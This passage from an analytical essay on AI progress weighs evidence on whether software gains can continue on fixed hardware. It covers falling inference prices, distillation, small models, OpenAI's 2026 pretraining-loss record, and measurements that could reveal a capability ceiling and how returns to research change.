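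Parts of that progress have clear limits, such as the peak speed of a chip. Better data is the largest item in both breakdowns, and Patel and Han point out that researchers can filter a fixed collection of text only so far. Progress in pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, could therefore stall unless AI-written data makes up for this. Patel and Han did not test whether it can. But automated researchers could easily run experiments to find which data helps, so this work might speed up after full automation. The gains from filtering may be smaller for large models, which have room to learn from nearly everything.

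Byrnes suggests more generally, though with little confidence, that people in machine learning quickly get close to the most efficient version of whatever they are trying to do, and that larger gains come from doing something different. If so, progress within the present approach could fade far below the ceiling, because the ceiling covers every possible approach.

### Falling prices and small models

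Prices have fallen much faster than training computation. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold each year. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

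Much of this fall has causes other than software. Chips get cheaper, competition cuts profit margins, and investors may be covering some of the companies' losses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They looked at open models, which leave little room for high margins because any company can run them, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. About 3-fold a year remained of an overall decline of 5- to 10-fold, or between half and two-thirds of the decline on a logarithmic scale. If the same shares apply to the 13-fold figure, software accounts for roughly 3- to 6-fold a year.

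Even the 3-fold figure includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the original training computation, but the larger model had to be trained first. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the recent gains in inference efficiency, because small models improve as the large ones they learn from get bigger and better. On fixed hardware the large model cannot keep growing, so this source of progress would weaken.

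Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress in ability. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. With that cost held constant, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast.

| Source | Yearly gain | What the figure includes besides software at constant scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | Gains that depend on larger training runs |
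| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | Little, but the models are very small |
| Byrnes | 1.9-fold | Little, but the split is a guess |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | Distillation from larger models |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | Cheaper chips, thinner margins and distillation |

The price of reaching a given score does fall more slowly over time, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. A technical limit could produce the same pattern, since every score has some cheapest possible way to reach it. Neither explanation implies that capability is near a ceiling, because old scores could get close to their lowest price while the same chips became able to reach higher ones.

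Small models give more direct evidence about the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on one consumer graphics card lag the leading models by a year or less on several measures. One small model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although it has about 21 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and used about the same amount of computation in training.

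Each such model proves that the ceiling for its hardware is at least as high as the model's own capability, even if a larger computer helped to produce the model. Researchers who had only a graphics card might never get near that ceiling.

### The loss data of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusually long internal record of its progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 models on a sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

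In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls as a power law of computation. In DeepMind's formula, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so steady growth in computation should bring smaller and smaller improvements.

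The acceleration still can't be used to measure how fast software was improving, because the published losses reflect computation as well as algorithms and data. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes most of the jump to catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. gw presents this as the default explanation, not an established fact. If it is right, the steep line combines several years of ordinary progress with a delayed increase in scale, and will not continue for long.

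The measurement may be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. A model that uses longer pieces has more to predict in each one, so its loss per piece is not comparable with that of a model that uses shorter pieces. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

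Other measures also suggest separate jumps rather than compounding acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, looks at an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and then held steady at the new pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the earlier acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

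Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the models still improved greatly over that time through reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The loss alone could therefore have wrongly suggested that OpenAI was close to a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Pretraining then began to improve again as well, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes as evidence that it has not levelled off.

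Nobody knows the loss floor for OpenAI's code, so we can't tell how close a loss of 0.76 is to it. The next table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to reduce the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 for different possible floors, using the power law from DeepMind's formula.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss at GPT-4 | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
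| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 270-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6-fold |

The same record could therefore reflect large gains close to a floor or small gains far from one. The computation used in OpenAI's largest known training run grew almost 50-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If the model with a loss of 0.76 used that much computation, then under the two lower floors the added computation would account for the whole improvement, unless loss on code follows a flatter curve than DeepMind's formula. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower than that.

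### What continued progress can rule out

Continued software progress on the same machine shows that the software had not yet reached the hardware's limit. It is much weaker evidence of how much room for improvement remains, as the maximum subarray problem illustrates.

Growing research effort can also hide falling returns. Suppose effort doubles every year and r is 2, so that software doubles twice a year. If r then falls to 1 while AI assistance makes effort double every six months, software still doubles twice a year, even though returns have halved. Something like this could have happened in 2026, when AI agents were rapidly adding to research at the leading companies. So even a real acceleration in software progress would be compatible with a falling r.

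A steady decline in r would be hard to see even with good data. In Forethought's median case, where r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 88 doublings away, each doubling of software lowers r by only 0.014. A fall of 0.15, the standard error of the chess estimate, would take 11 doublings, or almost three years at the recent pace. If the ceiling were only 20 doublings away, the same fall would take two and a half doublings, or about eight months. If returns decline steadily, the decline would be detectable sooner when the ceiling is near.

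Past gains support a rough forecast at best. *GATE*'s default ceiling matches a forecast that algorithms will improve about as much again as they already have. The small-scale results from Patel and Han and Byrnes show gains of only 1.6 to 2 orders of magnitude since 2019, so the same reasoning would predict about 2 more orders of magnitude instead of 4.

The past may also be a poor guide because AI researchers may work differently from human ones. An AI might develop theory for the equivalent of centuries without running an experiment, or learn from far fewer results than people need. We can infer little about the returns to such abilities from measurements of human research. But early automated researchers will probably work more like people, so current returns are still evidence about whether an explosion starts.

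### Measurements that would say more

The most useful measurement would be the gain in software per unit of research effort, with training computation held constant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain how a company could make this measurement. Suppose the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a 3.3-fold gain. But part of that gain may depend on the larger training run. To find out, the company trains a second model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this second model, the gain at constant computation is 2.5-fold.

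If cumulative research effort doubled between the two models, the first figure implies an r of 1.7 and the second an r of 1.3. Repeating the test every few months would show whether returns were falling even while progress sped up. Davidson thinks companies already measure their progress often enough that the correction would be small. A harder problem is that their experiment compute is also growing, so they would have to count it separately from the work of people and AI systems. If new ideas found with very little computation also worked in the largest training runs, that would be good evidence that research can continue on fixed hardware.

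Such data would considerably narrow the range of plausible outcomes. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to a fixed-hardware experiment. Participants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes in January 2025, and then only to about 2.3 minutes by that autumn. This slowdown is not clear evidence of rapidly falling returns. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* notes that participants were still finding deep ideas late in the contest, including a new form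 of attention at record 58. The public history leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can say how much effort each record took. And because the target never changes, the contest may be approaching the shortest time for that one task while better models remain possible on the same chips.

Loss data would be more informative if companies also published results at constant computation. A company could train each year's best algorithms with the same number of FLOP and test them on the same unseen text. It could estimate the lowest achievable loss on that text by training one design at many sizes and extrapolating the loss curve. If the yearly results levelled off well above that minimum despite growing research effort, pretraining would probably be close to what that amount of computation allows, at least under the current approach. Reinforcement learning would need a separate test.

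A third useful measurement is the smallest computer on which AI can do an expert's whole job. If one graphics card were enough, a large data centre could give a single AI researcher hundreds of thousands of times as much hardware. The data centre's capability ceiling would very probably be far above human level, unless extra hardware stopped helping soon after the first card. If an expert-level AI still needed most of a data centre after years of work, a ceiling near human level would be much more plausible for that data centre. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run 20 million AI researchers, which points towards the first case if an expert needs no more computing power than current models do.

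Developers hold most of the data for these tests, and existing transparency laws largely do not require them to publish it.
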